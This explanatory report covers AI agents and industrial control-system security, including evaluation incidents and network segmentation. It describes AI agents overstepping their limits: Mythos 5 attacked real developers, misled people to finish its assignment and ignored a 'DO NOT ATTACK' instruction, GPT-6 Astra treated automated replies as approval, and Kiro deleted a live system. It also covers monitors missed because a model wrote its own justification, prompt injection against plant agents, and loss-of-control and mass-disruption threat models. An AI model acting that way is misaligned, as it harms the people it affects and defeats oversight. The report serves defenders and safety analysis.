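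With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually said the attack was harmful and out of scope when asked directly. When it continued the task instead of being asked, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 added statements. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". The researchers note that such an instruction would normally come from the user or developer, not from a summary, so the model may have given it less weight.

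The model's written reasoning often described the maintainer as simulated, on weak grounds. For example, it treated a file of notes for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Honest mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion, so the pattern suggests that the model was reasoning towards the answer that let it continue.

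The replays were simulations, and a model that noticed this might attack more readily than it would on a real network. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised simulations too often. Noticing a simulation can also make a model look safer than it is. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected that they were testing its behaviour.

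Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic's own review also found a large difference between models. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

These results matter to anyone who plans to supervise an agent by reading its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident at Anthropic in which one of the company's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model had written a justification for it. A utility would do better to check what an agent does, such as which machines it contacts and which settings it changes.

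The incident looks more like an agent exceeding its task than an agent pursuing its own aims. Mythos 5 misled strangers to finish its assignment, and AISI found no attempt to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's systems. However, an agent that merely oversteps should stop when clearly told to, and the three attacks despite the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK" are a reason not to rely on agents stopping.

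### What stopped the attempts

A human maintainer recognised the malicious code and refused it. A member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July because one agent was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

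Many plants have no equivalent of the maintainer, who could refuse a request before it took effect. A controller that accepts unsigned commands does not check whether they make sense, so an agent that can reach it can act without anyone's approval. At a pumping station, the people who might stop a mistaken command would mostly see it only after the pump had responded.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and revised its test design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its work. Internet access used to be standard in cyber tests, but staff must now justify it each time. AISI also intends its monitoring to block out-of-scope actions, not just record them.

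Other developers had similar accidents. Help Net Security reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after a mistake left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website and altered its database, also because of a testing error. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's NCSC, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but all involved a lack of monitoring.

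The owner of a system may learn late that an AI agent has broken into it, as happened in Australia. In September 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and accessed files that were not public. The portal is far removed from hospital equipment. OpenAI apologised for the access and for notifying the government late, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). The Australian government now wants AI companies to report such incidents to the affected organisation and the national cyber agency. Early notice would matter even more to a plant, where staff may reset equipment and erase the evidence, as they did at the smaller Polish heating plant.

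### AI that operators connect to their own plants

AISI's agents had no connection to a plant, but some operators are building AI into their plants. The December 2025 joint guidance on AI in OT sorts these uses by how close they are to the machinery. Some modern PLCs run small predictive models that detect unusual readings or balance loads. In the control room, models monitor for early signs of equipment trouble, and others use the historian's records to predict when a machine will need maintenance.

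CISA and ASD's ACSC use a fictional company to show how an operator might decide whether AI is worth using. The company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The main risk it identifies is a modest one, that a wrong prediction could lead staff to replace a part too early. The agencies advise operators to compare AI with established methods first, and to choose it only if it best meets the need.

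The consequences of a failure depend on what the system can change. An error by a model that only advises a maintenance planner can waste money. If the model can change set points, the same error could stop a pump or overfill a tank before anyone has reviewed it.

### Errors without an attacker

A model can become less accurate when the process it was trained on changes, a problem engineers call drift. Suppose a model has learned how quickly a town's water tank usually empties in the evening, and the town then connects 500 new homes. The tank now empties faster, and the model may report a leak that does not exist. If it also controls the valves, it might cut off water to a district to stop the supposed leak.

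Even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms when real faults are rare. Suppose a generator fails once in three years and a model checks it every day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each healthy day. The model would produce about 11 false alarms in that time, so even if it caught the one real failure, about 11 of its 12 alarms would be wrong. Staff might then start to ignore it, or shut the generator down unnecessarily. The agencies therefore want operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults they expect.

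Language models can also produce plausible but false information. A fabricated pressure reading in a summary could mislead an operator who trusts it, even if the model has no access to the equipment. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own observations.

Ordinary automation can make similar errors, since it also depends on sensors and assumptions that can be wrong. But a conventional PLC program is easier to check because an engineer can read the rule that caused an action. The agencies note that an AI model's decisions may be hard to explain, which can lengthen recovery after a fault.

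### Permissions and the Amazon outage

In December 2025, an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, showed how an AI agent with permission to change a live system can cause an outage by making a poor decision. The Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

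Amazon disputes that AI caused the interruption. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. It also says the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it.

The two accounts are largely compatible. In The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, an Amazon spokesperson says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times text, as reposted on the discussion site Hacker News, adds that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers involved did not need the second person's approval that is normally required.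 Amazon is therefore probably right that better access controls would have prevented the outage. The agent's choice may still have mattered, since a person with the same permissions might have chosen a less drastic repair.

Amazon responded by introducing mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that the lack of a second check mattered. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. It had told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so there may have been an internal problem that customers never noticed.

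Deleting and recreating something can be much harder to reverse in a plant than in the cloud. A cloud company can usually rebuild software from stored copies, but a small utility may have to ask its integrator for the only copy of a PLC program, and the pump may stand idle until it arrives. If the error has burst a pipe or damaged a motor, restoring the program will not fix that.

An agent that works for a utility should therefore have fewer permissions than the engineer who uses it. An engineer may need to load new programs onto 40 pumping stations, but an agent investigating one station's missing readings needs only to read that station's data. If the agent needs to make a change, the operator can grant access for that job and withdraw it afterwards. This takes more administration than sharing the engineer's account, so a busy team would probably be tempted to skip it.

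### Planted instructions and exposed AI services

Permissions also limit what an outsider can achieve through prompt injection. Suppose a utility's AI agent reads maintenance reports and supplier emails and drafts work orders. If the agent can also change settings at the plant, a sentence hidden in an email could lead it to do so, without the sender needing a password or a connection to any industrial equipment. If the agent can only draft work orders, staff still have a chance to notice a strange request.

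Filtering suspicious text helps, but an operator cannot list every way to phrase an instruction. Mythos 5's behaviour in July suggests that suspicious text may also come from other agents, including agents whose users intended no attack.

An AI service on the public internet gives outsiders a more direct way in. Companies use agent-building programs to connect a model to databases, email, file stores and other software, often with stored passwords for each. An intruder who takes over such a program may be able to use all these connections. If one of them leads to a historian or a control-room server, the AI service becomes a link between the internet and the plant.

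Since 27 June 2026, attackers have been exploiting a flaw that lets outsiders run their own commands on Langflow, a popular program for building AI agents. CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix the flaw. It was the fourth Langflow flaw CISA had added since 2025 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

Exposed AI services can also multiply quickly, as dashboards for the penetration-testing tool ARTEX did within about four months of its release. The dashboards are weak evidence of how many utilities expose an AI service, because they belong to people running that tool.

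Counts of exposed industrial equipment would normally miss an AI service connected to a plant, because such a service usually responds like an ordinary web page. A utility that checks only its controllers could conclude that nothing is exposed even though outsiders can reach its data or equipment through a supplier's AI product. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask vendors whether a product can work on site without constant access to the internet or the vendor's cloud.

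### Human control and the direction of data

The agencies advise keeping a person involved in active control, which works well for slow decisions, such as whether to overhaul a generator next month. But nobody can approve every adjustment that a controller makes several times a second, and the agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. For fast processes, operators can set limits in advance. For example, a model might adjust the pump at the hilltop tank only while a separate sensor shows the level is between three and five metres. Outside that range, the PLC would ignore the model and follow its ordinary program.

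An approval step protects the plant only if a person makes the decision. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that the model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Staff who receive dozens of requests per shift may start approving them almost automatically. It is safer for the system to block a dangerous action until a named person approves it, and to send few enough requests that the person reads each one.

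The agencies also recommend deciding in advance how far the AI's accuracy or safety can fall before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators can test this fallback by switching the AI off during a quiet period. If staff cannot run the process without it, the plant can fix that dependency before the fallback is needed.

For many uses, the AI does not need access to the plant, so the plant can push data out, as the agencies recommend. They suggest one-way transfers where the data has to cross into the business network. A model that predicts a generator failure 30 days ahead needs the generator's readings but does not need to send commands. It can give its prediction to a maintenance planner, who has weeks to check it. The prediction would be about as good as with direct access, and a planted instruction or a bad decision by the model could not change a setting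 directly.

Sending data out creates a separate risk. Network diagrams, descriptions of a plant's control logic and equipment lists remain useful to an attacker for years, and they contain much of the process knowledge that most intruders lack. The Iranian-affiliated group collected similar information when it copied project files from American controllers in 2026. Readings such as pressures and flow rates are useful for less time, but the agencies warn that a model trained on them may retain them for longer. They advise operators to specify in the contract where the data is stored, whether the vendor may train models on it, and under what conditions the operator can switch off the AI features.

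## Whether one autonomous system could disable many facilities at once

Some AI researchers worry that one AI system, running as many copies, could shut down power, water or hospital services across a region faster than people can restore them. Simultaneous break-ins at many organisations now look plausible. There is much less evidence that an AI system could use them to cause lasting physical damage.

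The argument for taking the danger seriously has five premises:

1. Outsiders can reach many facilities, either directly over the internet or through an office network or supplier.
2. An AI system can break into them cheaply and in parallel.
3. Facilities share equipment, contractors and designs, so a method that works at one often works at others.
4. Some person, group or AI system would want to do it.
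5. The damage would outlast the response.

The counts of exposed equipment leave little doubt that many facilities are reachable. The other premises need more support.

### Why cyberattacks have rarely had large effects

Until recently, anyone who wanted to disable many well-run facilities needed many skilled people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why cyberattacks have seldom had broad, lasting effects. Attackers could not predict the results with confidence, secrecy rules complicated their work, and they could not assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to help attackers mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

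The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid took about 20 people to hit three distribution companies, so attacking thirty companies would have needed a far larger team. An attacker with a capable AI agent can run more copies of it, paying only for the computing time.

AI may help less with predicting an attack's effects. An attacker who wants to delay an army's departure has to know whether a town will lose power for an hour or a week. Such predictions matter less to attackers who only want disruption, as those who locked American water utilities out of their controllers in July 2026 apparently did.

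The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, said in February that attackers were using AI at several stages of their operations, but that nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of their progress and failed to recover from simple errors.

That finding was out of date by the summer. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the July incident at Hugging Face as a complete intrusion by an AI model, which found unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and uses the incident to argue for faster investment in AI attack and defence, so it benefits from making the incident sound dramatic. Still, agents that ran for 15 hours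 or more also solved AISI's hardest simulated network, so a tendency to lose track of long attacks no longer reliably limits what AI agents can do.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Such a model would largely satisfy the premise that one system could break into many facilities at once with little effort. OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which is reason for a cautious company to add safeguards but is much weaker evidence than a demonstration.

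### A thousand networks for $168,000

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, cost $168. At that price, attacks on 1,000 networks would cost $168,000. If every network resembled the simulated one and all the runs started together, half would finish within about 15 hours.

The actual cost would probably be higher than $168,000, because a median barely reflects a few long, expensive runs, and an agent that finds no way through keeps spending until it reaches its limit. But even ten times that amount, $1.68 million, would be a small sum for a government.

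The $168 covers only taking over a company's network from a starting point inside it. It excludes the cost of first getting into the network, because a setup error gave the models access to protected services. It also excludes the cost of dealing with defenders, since nobody responded to alarms, and of learning how a plant works and causing physical effects, since the range had no control equipment. The table adds these missing stages for 1,000 utilities. Every percentage in it is an unmeasured assumption chosen for illustration.

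| Stage | Low assumption | Utilities left | High assumption | Utilities left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gets into the office network | 30% | 300 | 60% | 600 |
| Agent takes over that network before anyone stops it | 50% | 150 | 80% | 480 |
| Agent crosses to the control equipment and gains control | 30% | 45 | 60% | 288 |
| Agent knows the process well enough to disrupt it | 20% | 9 | 60% | 173 |
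| Disruption lasts more than a day | 20% | about 2 | 50% | about 86 |

The two results differ by a factor of 48, although no single assumption differs by more than a factor of three. The price of an AI run is therefore a very poor guide to the danger. For a total of $168,000, the cost per lasting disruption would be about $93,000 in the low case and $1,900 in the high case, and a hostile state could afford either.

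Direct exposure changes the result much more than price does. If all 1,000 utilities had a controller on the open internet that accepted commands from anyone, the agent could skip the first three stages. Under the same low assumptions, 40 utilities would then have a lasting disruption instead of two. In the high case, the number would rise from 86 to 300.

### Different plants with the same weaknesses

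Critics of the mass-disruption argument often object that no two plants are alike. One town's waterworks has different pumps, pipes and control programs from the next town's, so an attacker has to start again at each. These differences have limited attackers who write their malware in advance, including those who attacked the Polish wind and solar farms.

Differences between facilities are less of an obstacle when the facilities share parts. The July lockouts worked at many American utilities, apparently because their controllers had similar connections to the internet. An AI agent can also adjust its method to each site, so differences between plants hinder it less than they hinder a fixed program. But the agent has to probe each unfamiliar system to learn how it works, and each probe may set off an alarm or stop something too early.

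Shared parts matter most for the risk that many facilities fail together. In the low case above, about two of the 1,000 utilities suffer a lasting disruption on average. If these disruptions were independent, the chance of ten or more in the same attack would be about 1 in 50,000. Suppose instead that 90 of the utilities use one contractor's design, that the agent has a 2% chance of finding a method that works on it, and that the other utilities are safe. The average is still about two (2% of 90), but the chance of 90 failures at once is 1 in 50. An average can therefore leave out most of the danger, and a government that wants to estimate that danger needs to know which utilities share a contractor or a design.

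Copies of one AI model also share weaknesses. If a decoy controller fools one copy, it will probably fool many others. A warning about one copy's methods would also help every other target. An attacker could vary the instructions or use several models, but this would take more work.

### Volt Typhoon and the difference between access and effect

To disable many facilities at the same moment, an attacker has to break into them beforehand and wait, because otherwise the first victims will warn the rest. Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government says works for the Chinese state, appears to have broken into facilities and waited in this way without AI.

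In February 2024, CISA, NSA and the FBI announced that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they say is backed by China, had broken into the office networks of American organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. It mostly used stolen accounts and the administrative tools already on the victims' computers, so there was little malware to detect. The agencies judged that the group was mainly preparing to move from the office networks to control systems and disrupt them in a crisis or war, rather than spying. China denies involvement.

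One victim was the public utility that supplies electricity and water in Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people. Dragos, which helped the utility respond, found that the intruders had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days and had taken data on operating procedures and the layout of the grid. A state was behind the intrusion, which is good reason to think that states consider even small utilities worth attacking.

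Nobody has publicly linked Volt Typhoon to a power cut or a loss of water. The campaign is strong evidence that a patient group can gain access to many organisations at once, but weak evidence either way about whether it could disrupt many at once. The group may have been able to cause disruption and chosen to wait, or it may have overestimated what its access would allow. Until somebody uses such access, outsiders cannot tell which is true, and perhaps the attackers cannot either.

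Intruders who want to keep access to a network for a long time must regularly check and repair it, because owners change passwords, replace servers and occasionally search for intruders. For a human team, that work grows with every new victim. AI agents could do much of it, which suggests that their main contribution to a campaign like this would be to let a small team hold access to many more networks. While waiting, the agents could also study each victim's diagrams and procedures to gain the process knowledge that most intruders lack.

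### Knowing the process and working by hand

An attacker with access to a control system still has to understand the industrial process it runs to do serious harm. Dragos found that AI gave the intruder at Monterrey no new industrial techniques, and AISI has tested a model on a simulated plant in only one of its ranges. Most attackers who reached real controllers caused short outages they could not control.

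That is a good reason to doubt predictions of poisoned water or exploding boilers, but a blunt attack like the July lockouts needs far less knowledge. An attacker who locks the controllers at 300 sites may cause a shortage at some of them, even without knowing what the effect will be at any one site.

Staff can usually restart such a site by hand, as they did in Braham. But many sites also need a technician to reload programs or replace damaged devices, and those technicians work for a limited number of contractors.

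Suppose one contractor has three crews, each able to restore one site a day. If 30 sites fail, the last waits ten days. If 300 fail, with the same damage at each, the last waits 100 days. Neighbouring utilities often lend each other staff after storms, which would shorten the wait, but they could not if the same attack had hit them too. This is the best argument that the damage could outlast the response, and it depends more on how many sites need outside help than on how clever the sabotage is.

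Failures can also spread between services. In its study of a hypothetical campaign against American infrastructure, RAND concludes that an attack on any one of seven classes of system could have outsized effects, because each depends on others. A power cut stops water pumps, a telephone failure makes it harder to send out repair crews, and hospitals need both power and water. The scenario draws on reports of real attacks, but it describes the possible effects of a successful attack without estimating how likely one is to succeed.

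The attacks in Ukraine and Poland did not destabilise the wider grid, which suggests that such a cascade is hard to start. Water systems are less interconnected than power grids, so one town's failure does not usually cut off the next town's supply, but neighbouring systems usually cannot make up for the loss either.

### Who would want to do it

States have the clearest motive to disable many facilities at once. Iranian-affiliated attackers disrupted American water and energy organisations during the 2026 war, and US agencies believe that Volt Typhoon was preparing for a similar conflict. But a state may hold back because its rival could respond with missiles, and because a blackout would reveal access that took years to build. Criminals usually want payment and gain little by disabling services that payment can't quickly restore, although a careless criminal's AI agent might disable them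 by accident.

In a more disputed version of the argument, an AI system attacks on its own initiative. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) warned that companies were moving towards AI systems that act and pursue goals by themselves, which could result in "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Such a system might attack infrastructure to hinder people trying to shut it down, or because the attack helped with some other goal.

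Bengio and colleagues write that people would lose control of an AI system only if it had abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. They describe the setting by how critical the connected systems are (power grids, for example), what the AI can reach, and what it is permitted to do. Experts disagree about all three conditions, and some consider the scenario implausible.

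A company can deny its AI agent any connection to a power station, but an agent with open internet access can still contact any controller that accepts public connections. If the controller also accepts commands without authentication, the agent can operate it. The number of exposed controllers therefore affects what an AI system could do even when nobody has connected it to a plant.

There is little evidence that autonomous systems are inclined to cause harm on the scale of disabling many facilities at once. The agents that attacked real developers during AISI's July tests were trying to finish an assignment, not to seize control. However, a similar agent with a badly chosen assignment and access to many sites could cause widespread damage without intending to.

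*Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes a RAND exercise in which participants responded to a large cyberattack that a rogue AI might have caused. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if an AI agent had spread as widely as the scenario assumed. The exercise is evidence of how prepared the participants felt, but it cannot show how likely such an attack is, because the scenario assumed that the AI had already spread.

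### An attacker that needs electricity

Data centres need power, cooling and maintenance, so an AI system that blacked out a country might disable itself. A RAND researcher wrote in Scientific American that an AI would have to do four things to wipe out humanity: adopt that objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without humans to support it. The researcher's team concluded that all four were necessary.

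That is a strong argument about extinction, but mass disruption is a smaller task that an AI system could carry out without having to survive the collapse of society. It could attack one region from computers in another, or attack water works and leave the grid alone. Large data centres usually have generators that can keep them running through a short blackout. An AI that planned carefully for its own future would still have reason to avoid a long national blackout, since it would depend on fuel deliveries and repairs.

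The need for computers also limits an AI system. Malware that relies on a company's AI model stops receiving instructions when the company closes the account. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers could avoid this by putting a model inside the malware, but that current models are too large. They also found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud servers, which would make it harder for an AI to set up copies of itself. A person who uses an agent as a tool can supply the computers, so these limits apply mostly to an AI acting alone.

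### Defenders with the same tools

The owner of a network can use AI to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that British government teams tried this across nine organisations, and that the tokens for a month's work cost £13,000, or about £1,400 per organisation. Defenders also have advantages over intruders, including network diagrams, legitimate passwords and permission to take the time they need.

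Attackers and defenders can now find weaknesses easily, but fixing them is still difficult. Britain plans an AI-based national defence called Cyber Shield. The Record reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair of flaws does not, and the plan has no timeline. Repair is even harder in a plant, where an operator may have to wait weeks for a planned shutdown. The NCSC now tells organisations to fix flaws within hours, which many plants cannot do.

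Bengio and colleagues also note that organisations in critical sectors are reluctant to rely on AI tools because there are no standard ways to check their quality, while attackers can accept a tool that sometimes fails. Crashing a controller is arguably a success for an attacker, but a defensive AI that does so causes the outage it was supposed to prevent. The attackers' advantage is smaller in the office network, where defenders can let AI monitor traffic and isolate a suspicious computer without affecting physical equipment such as pumps. An intruder who comes through that network has to get past this protection first.

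### Models that anyone can download

If an attacker used a hosted model against 1,000 networks, the campaign would run through accounts at one AI company, which could shut it down. No company could do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters. The speed at which open-weight models improve therefore affects how long companies can limit attacks this way.

In a post quoted by Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of NCSC writes that "Astra-comparable cyber capabilities will likely become available in open models during 2027". He bases this on AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four to six months.

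Other measurements give similar or slightly longer lags. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short cyber exercises. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network that models first finished in April, it did only about as well as a closed model from November 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the later GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on an index that combines several tests.

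If open models trail by four to seven months, they would match AISI's December results between April and July 2027. This forecast assumes the lag holds during unusually fast progress. AISI warns that its measurement does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the Astra models have since made another. If the lag doubled to 14 months, open models would reach that level in early 2028. The delay would help defenders, but many utilities plan equipment replacements over much longer periods.

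An attacker who downloads a model also needs computers to run it. Large models need expensive servers, and an attacker who wanted 1,000 agents working at once would have to buy, rent or steal many of them. Running the agents one after another would take far fewer servers, as long as the attacker could keep each foothold hidden until the last agent had finished. A small group with an open-weight model could try to copy Volt Typhoon in roughly this way.

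The head of NCSC has warned that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). This is a much weaker prediction than mass disruption, since an AI-powered attack could affect only one company's email. Most of the controllers now in service will still be running in two years, and many will still accept commands from any machine that can connect to them. Until utilities replace those controllers, much of their protection will come from limiting which machines can connect.

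## Network segmentation and controlled remote access

An operator who cannot replace controllers that accept commands from any machine can use segmentation to limit which machines can reach them. Internet scans cannot find the controllers in a well-segmented plant, and an intruder in the office network must get through at least one guarded connection to reach them. Segmentation protects much less against an intruder who has a valid password for that connection. Field assessments also suggest that most plants have gaps in their segmentation.

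### Levels, zones and conduits

Engineers often describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, which Theodore Williams and colleagues at Purdue University developed in the early 1990s to organise factory computing rather than to secure it. The boundaries between its layers turned out to be convenient places for barriers, and security specialists later added a buffer zone at level 3.5.

| Level | Contents | At a water utility |
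|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Office and company-wide systems | Billing, email |
| 3.5 | Buffer zone between office and plant | Copy of the historian, remote-access gateway |
| 3 | Systems that serve the whole site | Historian, engineering workstation |
| 2 | Supervision of the process | Operator displays, SCADA server |
| 1 | Controllers | PLCs |
| 0 | The process itself | Tank sensor, pump motor |

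In the strict form of the model, each level communicates only with the levels directly above and below it, so a command from the billing office would have to pass through every level in between to reach a pump. A cellular router in a pumping station's cabinet breaks this rule by connecting level 1 straight to the internet. AI products can break it too. In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey on AI threats, as summarised by Help Net Security, 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure whether another 26% could.

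IEC 62443, an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, groups equipment into zones by similar security needs instead of by layer, and calls the controlled paths between zones conduits. A PLC that doses chlorine and one that runs the car park lights belong in different zones, even if both are at level 1. Operators can make zones very small. NCSC gives the example of a sensor that is allowed to communicate only with its own controller.

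The standard also defines four security levels, separate from the Purdue levels, based on the attacker a zone should withstand. Level 2 should stop deliberate attackers with simple means and few resources, and level 3 should stop those with sophisticated means and industrial skills. Capable AI agents make this distinction less clear, because they may now give sophisticated means to a person with little money and no industrial training. An operator who chose level 2 a few years ago has reason to reconsider.

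### The devices that enforce a boundary

A firewall usually separates zones. Simple firewalls pass or block a message according to its source, destination and service. More capable ones inspect the message's contents, so an operator can let the office read a tank level but block any command that changes a PLC. If the traffic is encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt it first, and an intruder who takes over the firewall can then read or alter everything that passes through it.

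A buffer zone lets office staff use plant data without connecting to the plant network. The plant's historian, a database of operating records, sends its data to a second historian in the buffer zone, and managers query that copy. An intruder who takes over the copy can read the data but still has to cross another firewall to reach the controllers.

A contractor who connects through a jump host logs in, ideally with a second proof of identity, and works on one permitted machine in a session that the operator can watch and record. Many operators instead give contractors a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that can attach the contractor's laptop to the plant's network. NCSC warns that if the network has no internal divisions, the contractor may be able to reach every device on it. The SANS Institute adds that a VPN with a second proof of identity confirms who is connecting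 but does not limit what that person does next.

One-way gateways, also called data diodes, use hardware that can carry data out of a plant but not back in. One design has a light transmitter at the plant's end of a fibre and only a receiver at the other end, so a stolen password or software error cannot reverse the flow. This suits copying historian records, but a utility cannot use it to start a pump remotely. An operator could add a second diode pointing inwards, with software to process incoming data, but NCSC advises against this because the software would be handling untrusted data from outside.

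### Closing inbound connections

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its partners released NCSC's secure connectivity principles on 15 January 2026. The eight principles are goals, not minimum requirements. Before any technical work, the operator should write down why a connection is necessary, what an intruder could do with it, and which senior person accepts the risk. The operator might find that there is no good reason to keep a modem that an integrator fitted for convenience.

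To limit exposure, NCSC wants every connection between a plant and the outside to start from inside the plant. A device that offers remote access normally waits for incoming connections, so a scanner can find it by trying to connect. Under NCSC's approach, the plant's equipment connects out to a gateway that the operator controls. The plant's firewall discards any message that isn't part of a connection the plant opened, so a scanner gets no reply. A supplier who needs access connects to the gateway, which checks the supplier's identity and relays the session.

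Once the plant has opened a connection, data can flow both ways, so the rule keeps strangers out but does not stop somebody who has taken over the gateway. The NCSC therefore wants operators to keep the gateway up to date and enable each connection only while somebody needs it. If a supplier's technician works on a plant for two hours a month, this cuts the time in which a thief could use the technician's password from about 730 hours a month to two.

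The other principles are meant to limit what can go wrong. NCSC recommends one standard route for all suppliers and says operators should not enforce a boundary with products that no longer receive security updates. Systems that only analyse data should not be able to issue commands. Operators should also monitor all connections and have a plan for isolating the plant.

### Redesigning a pumping station

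Suppose the PLC at the hilltop water tank sits behind a cellular router that has a public internet address and passes on any message it receives. The utility then makes six changes, drawn from NCSC's principles and the advice the FBI and EPA gave after the July 2026 lockouts.

| Change | Who can reach the controller afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | Anyone on the internet |
| 1. Set strong, unique passwords on the router and PLC | Anyone on the internet, though fewer people can log in |
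| 2. Accept connections only from the utility's and integrator's addresses | Any machine behind those two addresses, and anyone who can exploit a flaw in the router |
| 3. Move the station to a private mobile network | The utility, the integrator, and possibly other devices on the private network |
| 4. Let the router connect only outwards, to a gateway in the utility's buffer zone | The control-room server, and anyone who takes over that server or the gateway |
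| 5. Give the integrator access through a jump host, for approved jobs only | The control-room server, a named technician during a job, and anyone who takes over the server, gateway or jump host |
| 6. Block program changes at the station and turn the PLC's key switch to "run" | The same people, but only somebody at the station can change the program |

A password alone leaves a controller visible from the internet and offers little protection if the controller's protocol accepts commands without a login. Restricting access to a list of permitted addresses blocks almost all outsiders, but the computers in an office usually share one public address, so an infected laptop in the billing department would also be allowed through.

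The private mobile network hides the station from internet scans. But the attackers who stopped a Polish heating plant's turbine came through such a network, because nobody had blocked traffic between its customers' devices. The fourth change also blocks that route, since the router now accepts only traffic from its own link to the gateway.

After the fifth change, an attacker needs to take over one of a few machines, all of which the utility can monitor. An intruder who controls the control-room server could still start or stop the pump, because the utility needs to be able to do that from the server. The sixth change makes it much harder to remove the five-metre limit from the program, as the Iranian-affiliated group did with safety limits at one American victim. However, the integrator then has to drive to the station to correct a programming fault instead of doing it remotely.

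### How intruders reached the safety controllers in Saudi Arabia

The 2017 Triton attack got through several layers of separation. According to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), the malware targeted the safety controllers, which stop the process when it becomes dangerous, at a Saudi petrochemical refinery. An E&E News article reprinted in knak.jp's *PetroRabigh へのmalware TRITON による攻撃* identifies the site as the Petro Rabigh complex. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August 2017, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline, while engineers in the control room noticed nothing unusual on their screens.

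According to Dragos, the intruders got in by capturing passwords and reusing them on the company's VPN. From the office network they moved into the plant network, collected more passwords, and reached the engineering workstation that programs the safety controllers. Their malware then sent new instructions to the controllers in the manufacturer's own protocol. The method of entry is less certain than the rest of this account, because LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), a set of university lecture notes, lists it as unknown. The notes estimate that the intruders entered the office network in 2014, about three years before the shutdown.

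*TRITON How It Disrupted Safety Systems And Changed The Threat Landscape* (Carcano, 2018) explains the attack with a diagram in which a buffer zone separates the office from the plant and the safety controllers have their own network. These layers did not stop the intruders because legitimate connections ran through them. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* reports that the refinery had in some way integrated its safety system with its process control system. Any workstation that can communicate with both systems is a conduit between them, even if the network diagram doesn't show it as one.

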